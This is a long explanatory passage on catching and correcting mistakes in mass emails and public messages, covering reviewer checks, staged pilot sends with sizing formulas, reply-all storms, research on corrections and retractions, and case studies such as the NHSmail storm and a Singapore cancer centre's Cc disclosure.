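A second reader may share the sender's false belief about what a message contains. The official who leaked the Afghan resettlement spreadsheet in 2022 did not know about most of its records because they were in hidden rows. Young (2026), in *Afghanistan Relocations and Assistance Applicants Data Breach*, reports that the ministry later told the House of Commons Defence Committee that a second check would probably not have found them. The ministry's second-check policy might not have applied anyway, since it covered emails to several outside recipients and this one went to a single person.

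A reviewer who knew about hidden rows could have searched for them, as government guidance already required. Young suggests sending such data as a PDF or CSV file instead. A CSV file is plain text and cannot hide rows, so anyone who opened it would have seen thousands of extra names.

It also helps if the reviewer checks the facts against a separate source. If an email says a school will close on Monday, the reviewer should look up the date in the school calendar rather than ask the author, who can only confirm that they still believe it.

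### When approval becomes routine

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before giving it to a patient. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, describe how these checks can become automatic. Each nurse may rely on the other to pay attention, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. In one study, nurses carried out more than 90 percent of the required checks, but only about 1 percent of the checks were fully independent.

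Zhao and colleagues conclude that there is still too little evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors. An earlier review they discuss found only three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses did the checks.

In one study described by Garrod and colleagues, pharmacists cancelled nearly half of the mistaken medication orders that researchers identified. A pharmacist has different training from the doctor and examines the order separately, which may explain why this check works better than two nurses reading a label together. A second check can also make the first person careless. One clinician described placing orders in a hurry and relying on the pharmacist to catch any errors.

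This suggests asking for approval of a broadcast only when a mistake would be serious, and choosing a reviewer whose job differs from the sender's. A payroll manager may spot a wrong salary figure that another communications officer would miss. The reviewer can write down the number of recipients and the main claim before approving, which is hard to do without reading the message.

An organization can also measure how often its reviewers catch errors by occasionally giving them a draft with a deliberate error, on a system that cannot send it. If they catch six out of ten, 60 percent is a reasonable first estimate of G(h) for a review. If they catch only one, the review delays messages but catches few errors.

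### When only recipients can see the fault

Some faults appear only when the message goes out. Los Angeles County's evacuation warning lost its target area during transmission, so rereading the text would not have helped. A mailing program may insert the wrong name into each email, or a link may open for employees but not for customers. Holding the message longer does not reveal such faults, but sending it to a small group first can.

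### When the message is urgent

For an urgent warning, the benefit of a hold is still p × G(h) × L, but its cost is now the harm from lateness in the cases where the warning was right. If each minute of delay causes harm D, a hold of h minutes is worthwhile only if

p × G(h) × L > (1 − p) × h × D

Suppose officials want to warn a town about a wildfire. A false warning would cost $2 million, and each minute spent delaying a real one would cost $50,000 in expected harm. Suppose also that 1 in 100 such warnings is false, because people write them under pressure. A two-minute review that catches 80 percent of errors would then save $16,000 on average but cost $99,000, so the officials should not wait for it. A ten-second look at the map that catches half of the errors would save $10,000 and cost $8,250, so it is just worthwhile.

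An agency can approve the wording of its warnings in advance, so that officials only have to check the place and time during an emergency. A two-person rule, such as the one Hawaii adopted after its false missile alert, adds only seconds if both people are on duty in the same room. It could add many minutes if one of them is asleep at home, so the agency also needs a rule for sending without the second person.

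A deferral rule that holds all outgoing mail for an hour will also hold the email correcting a mistake, while people continue to act on the original. Classic Outlook allows exceptions to its rules, such as for messages marked as high importance, and the sender should set up and test that exception in advance. A moderated list needs a moderator who can approve a correction at any hour.

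## Sending to a small group first

In staged sending, the sender delivers a broadcast to a small part of the audience, the pilot group, and sends it to everyone else only if no fault appears. The pilot group can notice faults that the author and the reviewer could not see, such as a wrong name or a link that doesn't open for them. However, the pilot group still receives any faulty message.

### Where the method comes from

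Software companies release new versions this way, a practice called canarying. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes how engineers give a change to a small share of users for a limited time, compare the results with those for everyone else, and decide whether to continue. They do this even after thorough testing because some defects appear only in real use. In Google's example, a faulty version fails on 20 percent of requests but handles only 5 percent of the traffic, so just 1 percent of all requests fail.

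Companies differ in whom they choose first. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes a typical launch, in which a feature went first to the engineers who had built it. It then went to 1, 10 and 100 percent of employees, to 5 percent of users in one region, and finally to 1, 10 and 100 percent of users worldwide. For changes to web server settings, Facebook's engineers picked a region at random and compared it with the others, according to @Scale's *Limiting the Blast Radius*. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, adopted gradual release for most configuration changes after two global outages in late 2025. On one of its systems, customers on free plans get changes first. That limits the damage from a failure, but those customers may use the service differently from paying ones.

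Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates releasing in stages can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice. Sending a broadcast in stages also limits how many people receive a mistake. But broadcasts may not benefit as much as software, because a company can restore the old version for affected users but can't take back a pilot email that has already arrived.

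### Batches in bulk-mail services

Many bulk-mail services can split a mailing into batches, though usually for a different reason. Mailchimp lets senders choose the number of batches and the wait between them to avoid overloading their websites, according to Intuit's *Schedule Batch Delivery*. Zoho allows up to 25 batches, between 15 minutes and six hours apart. These batches go out on a timer, so someone has to watch for problems and cancel the remaining batches if any appear.

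Commerce7's *Campaign Batch Sends* describes how the online sales platform sends emails in batches and can stop a mailing automatically. The batches grow as more addresses prove genuine, for example because a customer has opened an email or placed an order. If too many emails bounce or too few people open them, the system blocks the remaining batches. When fewer than half of the addresses on a list have proved genuine, it waits at least four hours between batches and sends only between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. These checks are good at finding a bad address list, but they would miss a wrong date in the email because the error doesn't affect how often people open it.

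### How to run a pilot

1. Send the message to a few colleagues first. They are forgiving, and a recall is more likely to work in the organization's own mailboxes than elsewhere.
2. Draw the pilot group at random from every segment of the audience. A segment is any group that gets a different version of the message or might see it differently, such as people who read it in Spanish or have no company login.
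3. Give the pilot group a reply address of its own, and have someone read it.
4. Write down in advance what will stop the send. Good signals are a reply that describes a specific fault, a report that someone received a message meant for another person, and more bounces or spam complaints than usual.
5. Set a waiting time, and name the person who will decide when it ends.
6. If nothing has gone wrong, enlarge the batches in steps, for example to 10 percent of the audience and then to everyone.
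7. Keep the list of people who have received each batch, so that they don't get the message twice and a correction can reach them.

The separate reply address matters because the effects of a small pilot are easy to miss in overall figures. If a help desk takes 400 calls a day, five extra calls from a pilot of 1,000 people will look like normal variation. The same rate across 100,000 customers would mean 500 extra calls. Google's engineers measure the test group separately in small releases for the same reason.

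Stop signals can also be too sensitive. If the sender halts a mailing after every complaint, colleagues will soon ignore the stop signals. After a single complaint, the sender should hold the next batch until someone has read the complaint, and should stop the mailing only if the complaint is right.

The sender also needs to test the stop control before relying on it. According to Intuit's *Cancel a Campaign*, Mailchimp's button for halting a campaign while it is going out works only on the Premium plan and only for campaigns with at least 10,000 recipients, so an organization can't practise on a dozen colleagues. More people may receive the message than the screen shows when the sender clicks the button, and the final count can take several hours. SendGrid, which sends email for other companies' software, gives even less control. Twilio's *Stopping an in-progress send* warns that stopping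 an accidental send isn't always possible and suggests, as a last resort, changing the account's access key, which may stop some of the emails.

Keeping later batches from starting is safer than trying to interrupt one. On SendGrid, the sender can schedule the second batch and pause it immediately. According to Twilio's *Cancel or pause a scheduled send*, a paused batch goes out only if someone resumes it, and SendGrid discards it 72 hours after its scheduled time. Waiting for a complaint before pausing is riskier, because SendGrid does not accept a pause in the last ten minutes before the scheduled time.

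### How large the pilot should be

Let f be the share of recipients whom a fault affects, and r the chance that an affected recipient reports it before the waiting time ends. A pilot of n people then produces at least one report with probability

1 − (1 − f × r)^n

Suppose a fault affects a fraction f = 1 percent of recipients, and a fraction r = 30 percent of those report it in time. Each recipient then has a 0.3 percent chance of reporting the fault in time. A pilot of 500 people has a 78 percent chance of producing at least one timely report, and a pilot of 1,000 has about a 95 percent chance. As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance requires a pilot of 3 / (f × r) people.

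A fault might affect about 1% of the copies of a message meant for 100,000 people. If a pilot send to 1,000 people reveals the fault, about 10 people will have received a faulty copy, compared with about 1,000 if the message had gone to everyone at once.

A larger pilot is more likely to catch the fault but exposes more people to it. If c is the chance of catching it and N the size of the whole audience, the expected number of people who receive the message is

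n + (1 − c) × (N − n)

For a faulty message to 100,000 people, with the same 1 percent and 30 percent, this gives:

| Pilot size | Chance of catching the fault | Expected number who receive the message |
|---|---|---|
| No pilot | 0% | 100,000 |
| 500 | 78% | 22,700 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 5,900 |
| 2,000 | 99.8% | 2,200 |
| 5,000 | Over 99.99% | 5,000 |

The best pilot size is roughly ln(N × f × r) / (f × r), or 1,900 people here. Doubling the audience to 200,000 raises it only to about 2,100, so a very large mailing does not need a very large pilot.

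The group size needed depends much more on how common the fault is. If every copy has the same broken link, nine people are enough for a 95 percent chance of a report. If the fault affects only 1 recipient in 1,000, it takes about 10,000. This is why senders enlarge the batches in steps. A first batch of 1,000 has only a 26 percent chance of producing a report of the rarer fault, but the chance rises to 95 percent once 10,000 people have the message. By then about 10 people have a faulty copy, instead of the 100 who would eventually have received one.

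Rare faults are often concentrated in one segment of recipients. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 recipients get a Spanish version, and its link is broken. A random pilot of 1,000 would include about two of them and might include none. If the sender includes at least ten of them, and each has a 30 percent chance of reporting the broken link, the chance of at least one report is at least 97 percent (1 − 0.7^10).

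### How many people report a fault, and how soon

The 30 percent reporting rate is the least certain number in this calculation, and the best available evidence suggests it is too high. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent fake phishing emails to 14,773 employees of one company over 15 months and gave them a button for reporting suspicious mail. Employees who used computers often and for varied tasks at work reported 22 percent of the emails. Those who rarely used computers reported 10 percent, and those who used only specialized software reported 8 percent.

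About 10 percent of the reports arrived within 5 minutes, 20 percent within 15 minutes and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. Even among the frequent users, a sender who waited half an hour would therefore receive reports from only about 8 percent of recipients. With r at 8 percent, a pilot of 1,000 people has a 55 percent chance of catching a fault that affects 1 percent of recipients, and a 95 percent chance requires about 3,700 people. If the sender waits for all the reports, r rises to 22 percent and the pilot needs only about 1,400 people, less than half as many.

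Phishing emails are an imperfect comparison. They are designed to look genuine, so many employees probably saw nothing to report, while most people notice when an email gets their name wrong. But a wrong name is harmless enough to ignore, and customers rarely have a reporting button.

People may also assume that somebody else will report the problem. Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005), in *Electronic Helping Behavior*, emailed 400 students to ask for the address of their university library's website. When the email appeared to have gone to nobody else or to one other person, 36 percent replied, compared with 14 percent when it appeared to have gone to 14 or 49 others. If reports of faults fell in the same proportion, r would drop from 30 percent to just under 12, and the pilot would need about 2,600 people. Blair and colleagues also describe a chat room study in which a request for help took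 longer to get an answer when more people were present, but this effect nearly disappeared when the request named one person. It may help to write to 20 people in the pilot individually and ask each to check the message.

Only recipients who open an email can report a fault in it. If 8 percent of recipients open a newsletter, as in the marketing study described earlier, and 30 percent of affected readers report the fault, r is 2.4 percent and the pilot needs about 12,500 recipients. Only about 1,000 of them will read it, so the mistake reaches as many people as before.

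Reply times for ordinary email are a rough guide to how long to wait before sending the rest. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) found that half of the replies between Yahoo Mail users came within 47 minutes and more than 90 percent within a day. Replies were slower at night and on weekends. These people already wrote to each other regularly, so strangers on a mailing list will probably take longer. If the message can wait, the sender can send the pilot on a weekday morning and the rest the next day. If the rest must go out the same day, the sender should use a larger pilot and wait at least a few hours. Zoho's shortest interval, 15 minutes, is too short for most people to notice and report anything.

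### Messages that staging doesn't suit

A disclosure error, in which a message reveals something true to the wrong people, does some of its harm as soon as the pilot group receives it. Google's engineers exclude data leaks from their calculations of how much a staged release can save. Staging still helps when each email discloses something different. If a billing program sends every customer somebody else's statement, a pilot of 1,000 customers exposes 1,000 statements instead of 100,000.

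News of layoffs is unsuitable for a pilot even if every word is correct, because the pilot group would learn about the cuts first and tell their colleagues within minutes, so most staff would hear the news as a rumor. With market-moving news, some investors could trade before others knew, which may be illegal. The sender can instead run a pilot with harmless content, using the same template, mailing list and type of link. This tests the technical side but doesn't check the facts in the real message.

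In an emergency, there is no time to send a warning to a small group first. In the earlier wildfire example, waiting half an hour for reports would cost about $1.5 million, far more than catching the occasional false warning would save. An agency can instead test the whole system on a quiet day, with a message clearly labelled as a test.

Public posts usually can't go through a pilot either, because the sender does not choose who reads them first.

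### Reply-all storms

Some faults appear only when a message goes to the full list. In a reply-all storm, some recipients of a message to a large list reply to everyone on it, others reply to complain about the replies, and the mail system slows down or fails.

On 14 November 2016, an IT consultant in Croydon emailed a list that should have had fewer than 20 people on it. A software error had added every account on NHSmail, the email system of England's health service, so about 840,000 accounts received the message. Some recipients replied to all, believing that they were writing to a small group. NHSmail carried 500 million emails in 75 minutes, compared with three to five million on a normal day, according to Digital Health News' *500m emails flood NHS during #replyallgate* (2017). Delays lasted most of the day. NHS Digital, which oversaw the system, stopped the replies by switching off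 reply-all for everyone and deleting the list.

The 500 million emails on NHSmail equal about 600 messages sent to all 840,000 accounts, so fewer than 1 account in 1,000 needed to reply. If a share s of N recipients each reply to all once, they generate s × N² emails. At the NHSmail rate, a pilot of 500 recipients would have generated about 180 emails on average, which nobody would have noticed.

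The consultant would have had no reason to run a pilot for 20 people. A limit on how many people one user can email at once would have stopped the message, whatever the sender believed. The NHSmail contract required a limit on the volume of email a user could send at once, but the supplier, Accenture, had not yet provided it.

Microsoft once had an email storm on an internal list of about 13,000 mailboxes. An employee estimated in Microsoft's *Me Too!* (2004) that it produced about 15.5 million messages in roughly an hour. The mail system took two days to recover. One cause was a bug that crashed part of the system only when a message had more than 8,000 recipients, so a pilot of 1,000 could not have triggered it.

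Trying to recall a message can also start an email storm. Microsoft's *It's Bedlam all over again…* (2006) describes an incident in which someone sent a message under the address of a list with 2,500 members and then tried to recall it. Each member's copy of Outlook reported the result to the apparent sender, which was the whole list. The 2,500 reports each went to 2,500 people, producing 6.25 million emails. A list of 50 people would have produced 2,500.

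To limit such storms, Microsoft 365 by default blocks further replies for six hours once ten people have replied to all within an hour on a message with at least 2,500 recipients, according to Microsoft's *Reply All Storm Protection Customizable Settings* (2021). The Australian government's configuration guide, ASD's *Mail flow*, uses the same values. Administrators can lower the recipient threshold as far as 1,000. During a block, the original sender should send any correction as a new message, because the system may stop a reply to all. Putting the recipients in the Bcc field prevents most storms, since a reply to all then goes only to the sender and anyone in the To or Cc fields.

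A pilot also doesn't show whether a web server can handle the full list. A page that opens for 1,000 people may crash when 100,000 follow the link at once. Sending in batches prevents this. L-Soft's *LISTSERV Maestro 12.0-26 Help Table Of Contents* recommends staggered delivery for a special offer that might overwhelm an online shop.

### Staging compared with holding

Sending a message to a small group first can expose errors that recipients can see, but only after that group has received it. A delay window gives the sender or a reviewer time to find an error before anyone receives the message.

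| Error | Holding the message | Sending to a pilot first |
|---|---|---|
| Missing attachment | Catches it if someone rereads the email | Usually catches it |
| Wrong date or false claim | Catches it if a reviewer checks the facts | Catches it only if recipients know better |
| Wrong names in a personalized email | Rarely catches it | Usually catches it |
| Link that fails for some recipients | Catches it only if the reviewer tests it as they would | Catches it if those recipients are in the pilot |
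| Secret in the text or attachment | Catches it if the reviewer finds it | Too late for the pilot group |
| Reply-all storm | Catches the risk if someone checks the list and its settings | Usually misses it |

Neither method is a good substitute for the other. Suppose that 50 of every 100 faulty broadcasts contain a false claim and the other 50 have a technical fault that only recipients can see. Suppose also that a hold catches 60 percent of the false claims and a pilot catches 95 percent of the technical faults. The hold alone would let 70 of the 100 go out to everyone, the pilot alone about 53, and the two together about 23. The faults that the pilot catches would still reach a small group.

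It makes sense to both hold a message for review and send it to a pilot group when it is important, can wait, and differs from one recipient to the next. For example, before emailing 100,000 customers their new prices, a company could have someone from the billing department check a sample of the figures, send the message to 2,000 customers, and release the rest the next day. The review should come first so that the pilot group doesn't receive the errors it finds. A short hold and a small pilot are enough for a routine newsletter, while a list of redundancies needs a long hold and no pilot.

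Any change to the message after the pilot weakens the evidence from it. Correcting a spelling mistake is unlikely to break anything, but replacing the template or the mailing list can introduce a fault that the pilot group had no chance to see. After a change like that, the sender should run a new pilot with different people.

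## Correcting a message that has gone out

If a faulty message gets past both the review and the pilot, the sender can still send a correction. This helps only if the people who read the original also see the correction and believe it. Most of the research concerns public posts and articles, where corrections tend to arrive after most readers have moved on. A sender who has every recipient's address and acts within minutes can expect to do much better.

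### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a scientific paper, it tells readers not to rely on the findings. In *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers* (2022), Peng, Romero and Horvát tested whether retraction reduces the attention a paper gets online. They matched each of 3,851 retracted papers with five others from the same journal with similar publication dates, numbers of authors and citation records. They counted mentions of the papers over time on social media, in the news, on blogs and in reference works such as Wikipedia.

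Papers that journals later retracted got more mentions than matched papers in the first six months after publication. But in the month before the retraction, 93.6 percent of the retracted papers had no mentions. Mentions fell no faster after a retraction than before, because there were so few left to prevent.

People did hear about the retractions. Over the following six months, the retracted papers again got more mentions than the matched ones, mainly because people were discussing the retractions. The counts can't show whether these people had believed the papers.

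Journals also take far longer to retract a paper than an organization needs to correct an email. Peng and colleagues found that papers retracted after more than seven months had received very little of their total attention in the last month before retraction. These results are good evidence about corrections that come months late, but weak evidence about those that come within ten minutes.

Readers may notice an error before its author does. Even before the retraction, tweets about retracted papers were more often critical than tweets about matched papers that were not retracted. Someone should therefore read the replies to a broadcast, especially in the first hour.

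### Whether an error always travels further than its correction

The journalist Silverman (2012) proposed a "Law of Incorrect Tweets", under which people repost a false report more than any later correction. The evidence was a chart by Gilad Lotan of the company SocialFlow, which tracked a false report from November 2011. NBC New York had tweeted that the city's police had ordered the station's helicopter away from the Occupy Wall Street protests. The police soon corrected the report on Twitter, and two NBC accounts also posted corrections, but the corrections reached fewer people than the original.

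Lotan argued that people repost what they would like to be true and that sensational stories spread furthest, but he had also seen corrections spread further than the errors. After a false report that Steve Jobs had died, for example, the story that spread was about the mistake. Silverman accepted that the "law" had exceptions.

Comparing how many people see an error and its correction can be misleading, because the correction may reach a million people and still miss most of those who read the error. Someone who sees only the correction gains little and may learn of an error they would otherwise have missed.

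### The cost of a late correction

Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter), deals with part of this problem by attaching the correction to the post. Volunteers write short notes about misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Anyone who sees the post after that also sees the note, but people who saw the post earlier may never return to it.

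Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X showed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers combined several posts without a visible note into a comparison that had grown in the same way until the note appeared. They estimated that a note reduced reposts after it appeared by 46.1 percent, but total reposts over the post's life by only 11.6 percent.

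The two figures are related by

overall reduction = e × u

where e is the reduction after the note appears and u is the share of reposts that would still have been to come. Dividing 11.6 by 46.1 gives a u of about 25 percent, so three quarters of the reposts had already happened. The same division gives u for notes that appeared at different speeds:

| Time from post to note | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in all reposts | Share of reposts still to come |
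|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

With delays of up to two days, notes lost only some of their influence on the people who saw them. Their overall benefit fell much faster because fewer people were left to influence. Slaughter and colleagues caution that posts that received notes quickly may differ from others in ways that also affect reposting, so speed may not explain the whole pattern.

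Notes had a weaker effect on how many people saw a post. They reduced later views by 13.5 percent and total views by 5.5 percent, which implies that about 59 percent of views came before the note. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the program's first four years, puts the share of the audience reached before the note at about 80 percent. That figure describes a typical post, while the lower one gives more weight to posts with millions of views.

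Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a larger sample and a different method in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024). A note reduced reposts made after it appeared by 62 percent, but total reposts by only 15.3 percent. Half of the reposts in a post's first 36 hours came within about six hours, while the median note took 18.1 hours to appear. The researchers estimated that total reposts would have fallen by 53.1 percent if every note had appeared two hours after the post.

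A very late correction can attract readers. When a note appeared more than 47 hours after a post, later views were 13.6 percent higher and replies 27 percent higher than in the comparison. Likes and reposts still fell, so the extra readers probably weren't endorsing the post. An organization that finds a trivial mistake in a month-old public post may do better to edit it quietly than to announce a correction.

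### When approval is the slow step

More recent studies still find long delays on X. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) gives a median of 15.3 hours from a post to its first helpful note. *Asking Grok* (2026) gives a median of 21 hours for posts that users had asked X's chatbot Grok about.

AI has made writing notes much faster. X has allowed AI programs to propose them since September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that the researchers' team runs at X's parent company. In June 2026 it wrote 52 percent of the notes that X showed to everyone. On posts where other writers also proposed a note, the program was first 60 percent of the time.

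People still have to rate each note before X shows it. *Better with Experience* (2026) found that notes about health received a verdict a median of six to seven hours after they were written, and that only about one in ten was ever rated helpful. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that proposed notes rose 59 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell 35 percent.

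An organization's approval process can delay a correction. An AI agent can draft one in seconds, but readers gain nothing if the draft then waits three hours for a director to approve it. Most of the delay in correcting Hawaii's missile alert also came before transmission. Organizations can shorten the wait by deciding in advance who may approve a correction and naming a deputy for nights and weekends.

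### Why people keep using withdrawn information

People who have read a correction, and can remember it, may still reason as if the original were true. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, demonstrated it in a series of experiments with a story about a warehouse fire. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It’s false, but I keep thinking*, describe the basic version:

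1. Students read a series of short messages about the fire, which may have begun with a short circuit in a closet.
2. One group read that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in the closet. A later message corrected this and said the closet had been empty.
3. The other group learned from the start that the closet was empty.
4. Everyone answered questions about the facts and about what might explain the fire.

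Both groups remembered the story about equally well. But those who had read the false detail were more likely to use it in their explanations, even though they had also read the correction. Laurent and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers and found the same effect.

The false detail seems to persist because it explains something. In another of Johnson and Seifert's experiments, readers relied on the false detail less when the correction gave a different cause for the fire. If a company has wrongly told customers that a payment failed, a correction that says only "your payment did not fail" leaves them wondering why they got the email, so it helps to add the reason, such as "our billing system sent this notice to the wrong list."

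The evidence for adding an explanation is not entirely consistent. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, ran a version of the experiment with 78 people online. A plain correction reduced references to the paint and gas cylinders in the story. So did a correction that blamed arson instead, but it was unclear from the data whether the arson explanation added anything. One sentence of explanation is still worth including, but only if the sender knows the cause, because a wrong guess would need another correction.

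The influence that remains after a correction is usually small. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found an average correlation of −0.05, where zero would mean that the correction had removed the influence completely. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the error, and less well when people had seen the error several times or the correction came late.

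In the warehouse experiments, by contrast, an immediate correction worked no better than a later one. But the later correction came only a few messages further on in a booklet, so the result is weak evidence about the difference between waiting ten minutes and waiting a day. Within a day, a recipient may also have acted on the original message by cancelling a trip or telling relatives.

Laboratory studies may make corrections look more effective than they are. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) combined 65 studies and found a correlation of 0.48 between corrections and reduced belief when researchers had invented the misinformation, but only 0.14 when it came from the real world. Much real-world misinformation concerns subjects on which people already have firm opinions. Few people have such opinions about the date of a school closure, so they should accept a correction from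 the school more easily. A company will find it harder to convince nervous employees that a message about layoffs was a mistake.

### Who should send the correction

A correction can embarrass the sender, who may be tempted to say nothing and let others point out the mistake. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues tested how staying silent would affect a news organization. They showed 2,862 Americans a simulated Twitter feed containing a false story from the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) about a Canadian who had become an executioner for the Islamic State. Participants then saw a second feed that contained, depending on their group, a retraction from the CBC, a tweet from somebody else questioning the story, both or neither.

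| What participants saw next | Thought the story was accurate | Change in trust in the CBC, on a 4-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.3% | Comparison group |
| Somebody else's doubts | 53.2% | −0.06 |
| The CBC's own retraction | 19.0% | −0.11 |

The retraction changed far more minds than the outsider's tweet and reduced trust in the CBC only slightly more. Seeing both messages corrected people's beliefs less than seeing the retraction alone, and trust fell by 0.14 to 0.17 points. The outsider's tweet may have confused people or distracted them from the clearer retraction.

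The comparison somewhat favors the retraction, because the CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short while the outsider only questioned the source. The experiment also measured trust after only one mistake. An organization that sends a correction every week could lose much more trust, and people might stop opening its corrections. But staying silent would not have fully protected trust in the CBC once somebody else had raised doubts, and would have left most of its readers misinformed.

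Short corrections from ordinary users do little to reduce belief in false posts or willingness to share them. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom saw Facebook posts about COVID-19. Some participants saw short comments under the false posts saying the posts were wrong. The comments reduced belief and willingness to share by 0.01 to 0.17 points on a four-point scale, and most effects were not statistically significant. Adding a link to a fact-check made little difference.

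British participants hardly believed the false posts to begin with, so the comments had little to correct. Longer comments might also have worked better. Still, an organization should send the correction under the same name as the original message rather than rely on a colleague to reply "I think this is wrong" in a group chat.

### Correcting a closed list

A correction to a closed list can go to every original address, so it can reach as many people as the original message. Even then, it can leave many people uncorrected.

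Suppose a message and its correction go to the same 10,000 people, and each person has an independent 50 percent chance of opening each one.

| | Opens the correction | Does not open the correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Opens the original** | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| **Does not open the original** | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Each message has 5,000 readers. Yet 2,500 people read only the error, and another 2,500 read a correction to something they had never seen.

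Real lists probably do better than this, because people who open one message from a sender are more likely to open the next. If 80 percent of those who read the error also opened the correction, only 1,000 would miss it. A clear subject line helps too, since people can read it without opening the email.

Some readers will not believe the correction. Let N be the number of recipients, a the share who read the error, b the share of those readers who see the correction, and s the share of those who see it but go on believing the error. If everyone who reads the error believes it at first, the number who remain misled is

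N × a × (1 − b + b × s)

In the CBC experiment, belief after the retraction was 30 percent of its level without one (19.0 / 63.3), so s could be about 0.3. Suppose the sender can also text everyone, and 90 percent of people read the text whether or not they opened the email. The results would be:

| Correction | Miss the correction | See it but still believe the error | Total still misled |
|---|---|---|---|
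| None | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Email | 2,500 | 750 | 3,250 |
| Email and text message | 250 | 1,425 | 1,675 |

A value of 0.3 for s is probably too high for a simple fact that the sender controls, such as the date of a meeting. If s is 0.05, about 2,600 people remain misled after the email alone and fewer than 500 after both messages.

These figures leave out forwarded copies. Under the earlier forwarding model, if each reader passes the message on to an average of 0.2 new readers, the 5,000 people who read the error would lead to another 1,250 readers, and the correction would normally miss them.

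Speed matters even more on a closed list than on X. If the correction arrives ten minutes after the error, most recipients will find both messages unread in their inbox. Many will read the correction first and so may never believe the error.

Some errors are not worth correcting. If 5,000 people spend 20 seconds each on a correction, it takes about 28 hours in total. That is well worth it to fix a wrong bank account number, but not a misspelled name.

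### Manchester Metropolitan University

In July 2026, Manchester Metropolitan University wrongly told some students by email, days before their graduation, that they had not earned enough credits to attend. The email also said that the university was cancelling their registration and would refund their guests' tickets, according to The Tab's *Manchester Met mistakenly tells students they’ve failed their degree days before graduation*.

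The university told The Tab that it sent an apology minutes later, followed by a text message, which could reach students who had stopped checking their email. No one was better placed than the university to say who had passed. The affected students, from the fashion institute and the school of education, were all due to graduate on 20 July.

In the apology, the sender blamed the booking system and wrote in large red letters, "PLEASE DISREGARD THAT EMAIL – YOUR INVITATION HAS NOT BEEN RESCINDED." Anyone who opened the apology could hardly miss this line, but it was about the invitation, and the worse news in the original email was that students had failed. "You have passed, and your graduation is going ahead" would have answered both worries.

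Even this quick correction could not undo the distress. One student said in a TikTok video that she had cried for a good 20 minutes, thinking she was the only one. The video also showed the emails to members of the public whom the university's follow-up messages could not reach. Anyone who had already phoned their parents had to phone them again. But the ceremony was still days away, so the correction came in time to prevent most of the practical harm, such as relatives cancelling their travel.

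### National Cancer Centre Singapore

On 18 September 2026, the National Cancer Centre Singapore emailed invitations to an event for people with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer syndrome and their families. CNA's *National Cancer Centre apologises* reported that the sender put the recipients' addresses in the Cc field instead of Bcc, so every recipient could see all 467 addresses. The centre apologized the next day and notified the health ministry and Singapore's data-protection regulator, which is investigating.

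One recipient said the National Cancer Centre had tried to recall the email two and a half hours after sending it, according to The Straits Times' *National Cancer Centre e-mail lapse allegedly exposes patients’ details including names, workplaces*. The centre also asked recipients to delete the email from their inboxes and trash folders, and not to circulate it or save or use the addresses.

This error was a disclosure, so a correction could not undo it. Each recipient could see the other 466 addresses, making 467 × 466, or about 218,000, separate disclosures. Even if 90 percent of recipients had deleted the email unread, the other 47 would still have had all 467 addresses.

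The centre stressed that the email had revealed only addresses, not phone or identity card numbers. But an address on this list suggested that its owner had a genetic condition or was related to someone who did, and many addresses included a name or an employer. The recipient who spoke to The Straits Times feared consequences at work, with insurance, and for children who might have inherited the mutation. Tan and Wun argue in *When ‘Reply All’ meets patient privacy* that calling the incident an administrative error understates it.

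After a disclosure error, the sender can still write again to ask recipients to delete their copies, which may prevent some further sharing. The sender should also explain exactly what the first message revealed, including what readers could infer from it, so that the people affected can decide what to do. They should also be given the name of someone to call. The sender must put the addresses in Bcc and must not quote the first message, because showing the addresses or the original text would repeat the disclosure.

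On a much larger list, even asking recipients to delete the message is unlikely to achieve much. In September 2026, CNA's *Nearly 100,000 Bee Cheng Hiang customers' email addresses exposed* reported a breach at a Singapore food company. The regulator blamed a human error made while using an AI tool to develop the company's email distribution code. If 99 percent of 100,000 people deleted such a list when asked, 1,000 would still have it.

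### A procedure for correcting a false message

1. **Stop the remaining sends.** Cancel queued copies, later batches and any automatic reminder that repeats the error. Save an exact copy of the original and its recipient list. If a recall is worth trying, one person can start it while another writes the correction.

2. **Check the new facts.** Have a second person compare them with a reliable source, such as the calendar or the payroll system. This should take a minute or two. If the truth will take longer to establish, send a short notice at once saying that the first message was wrong, what people should avoid doing, and when they will hear more.

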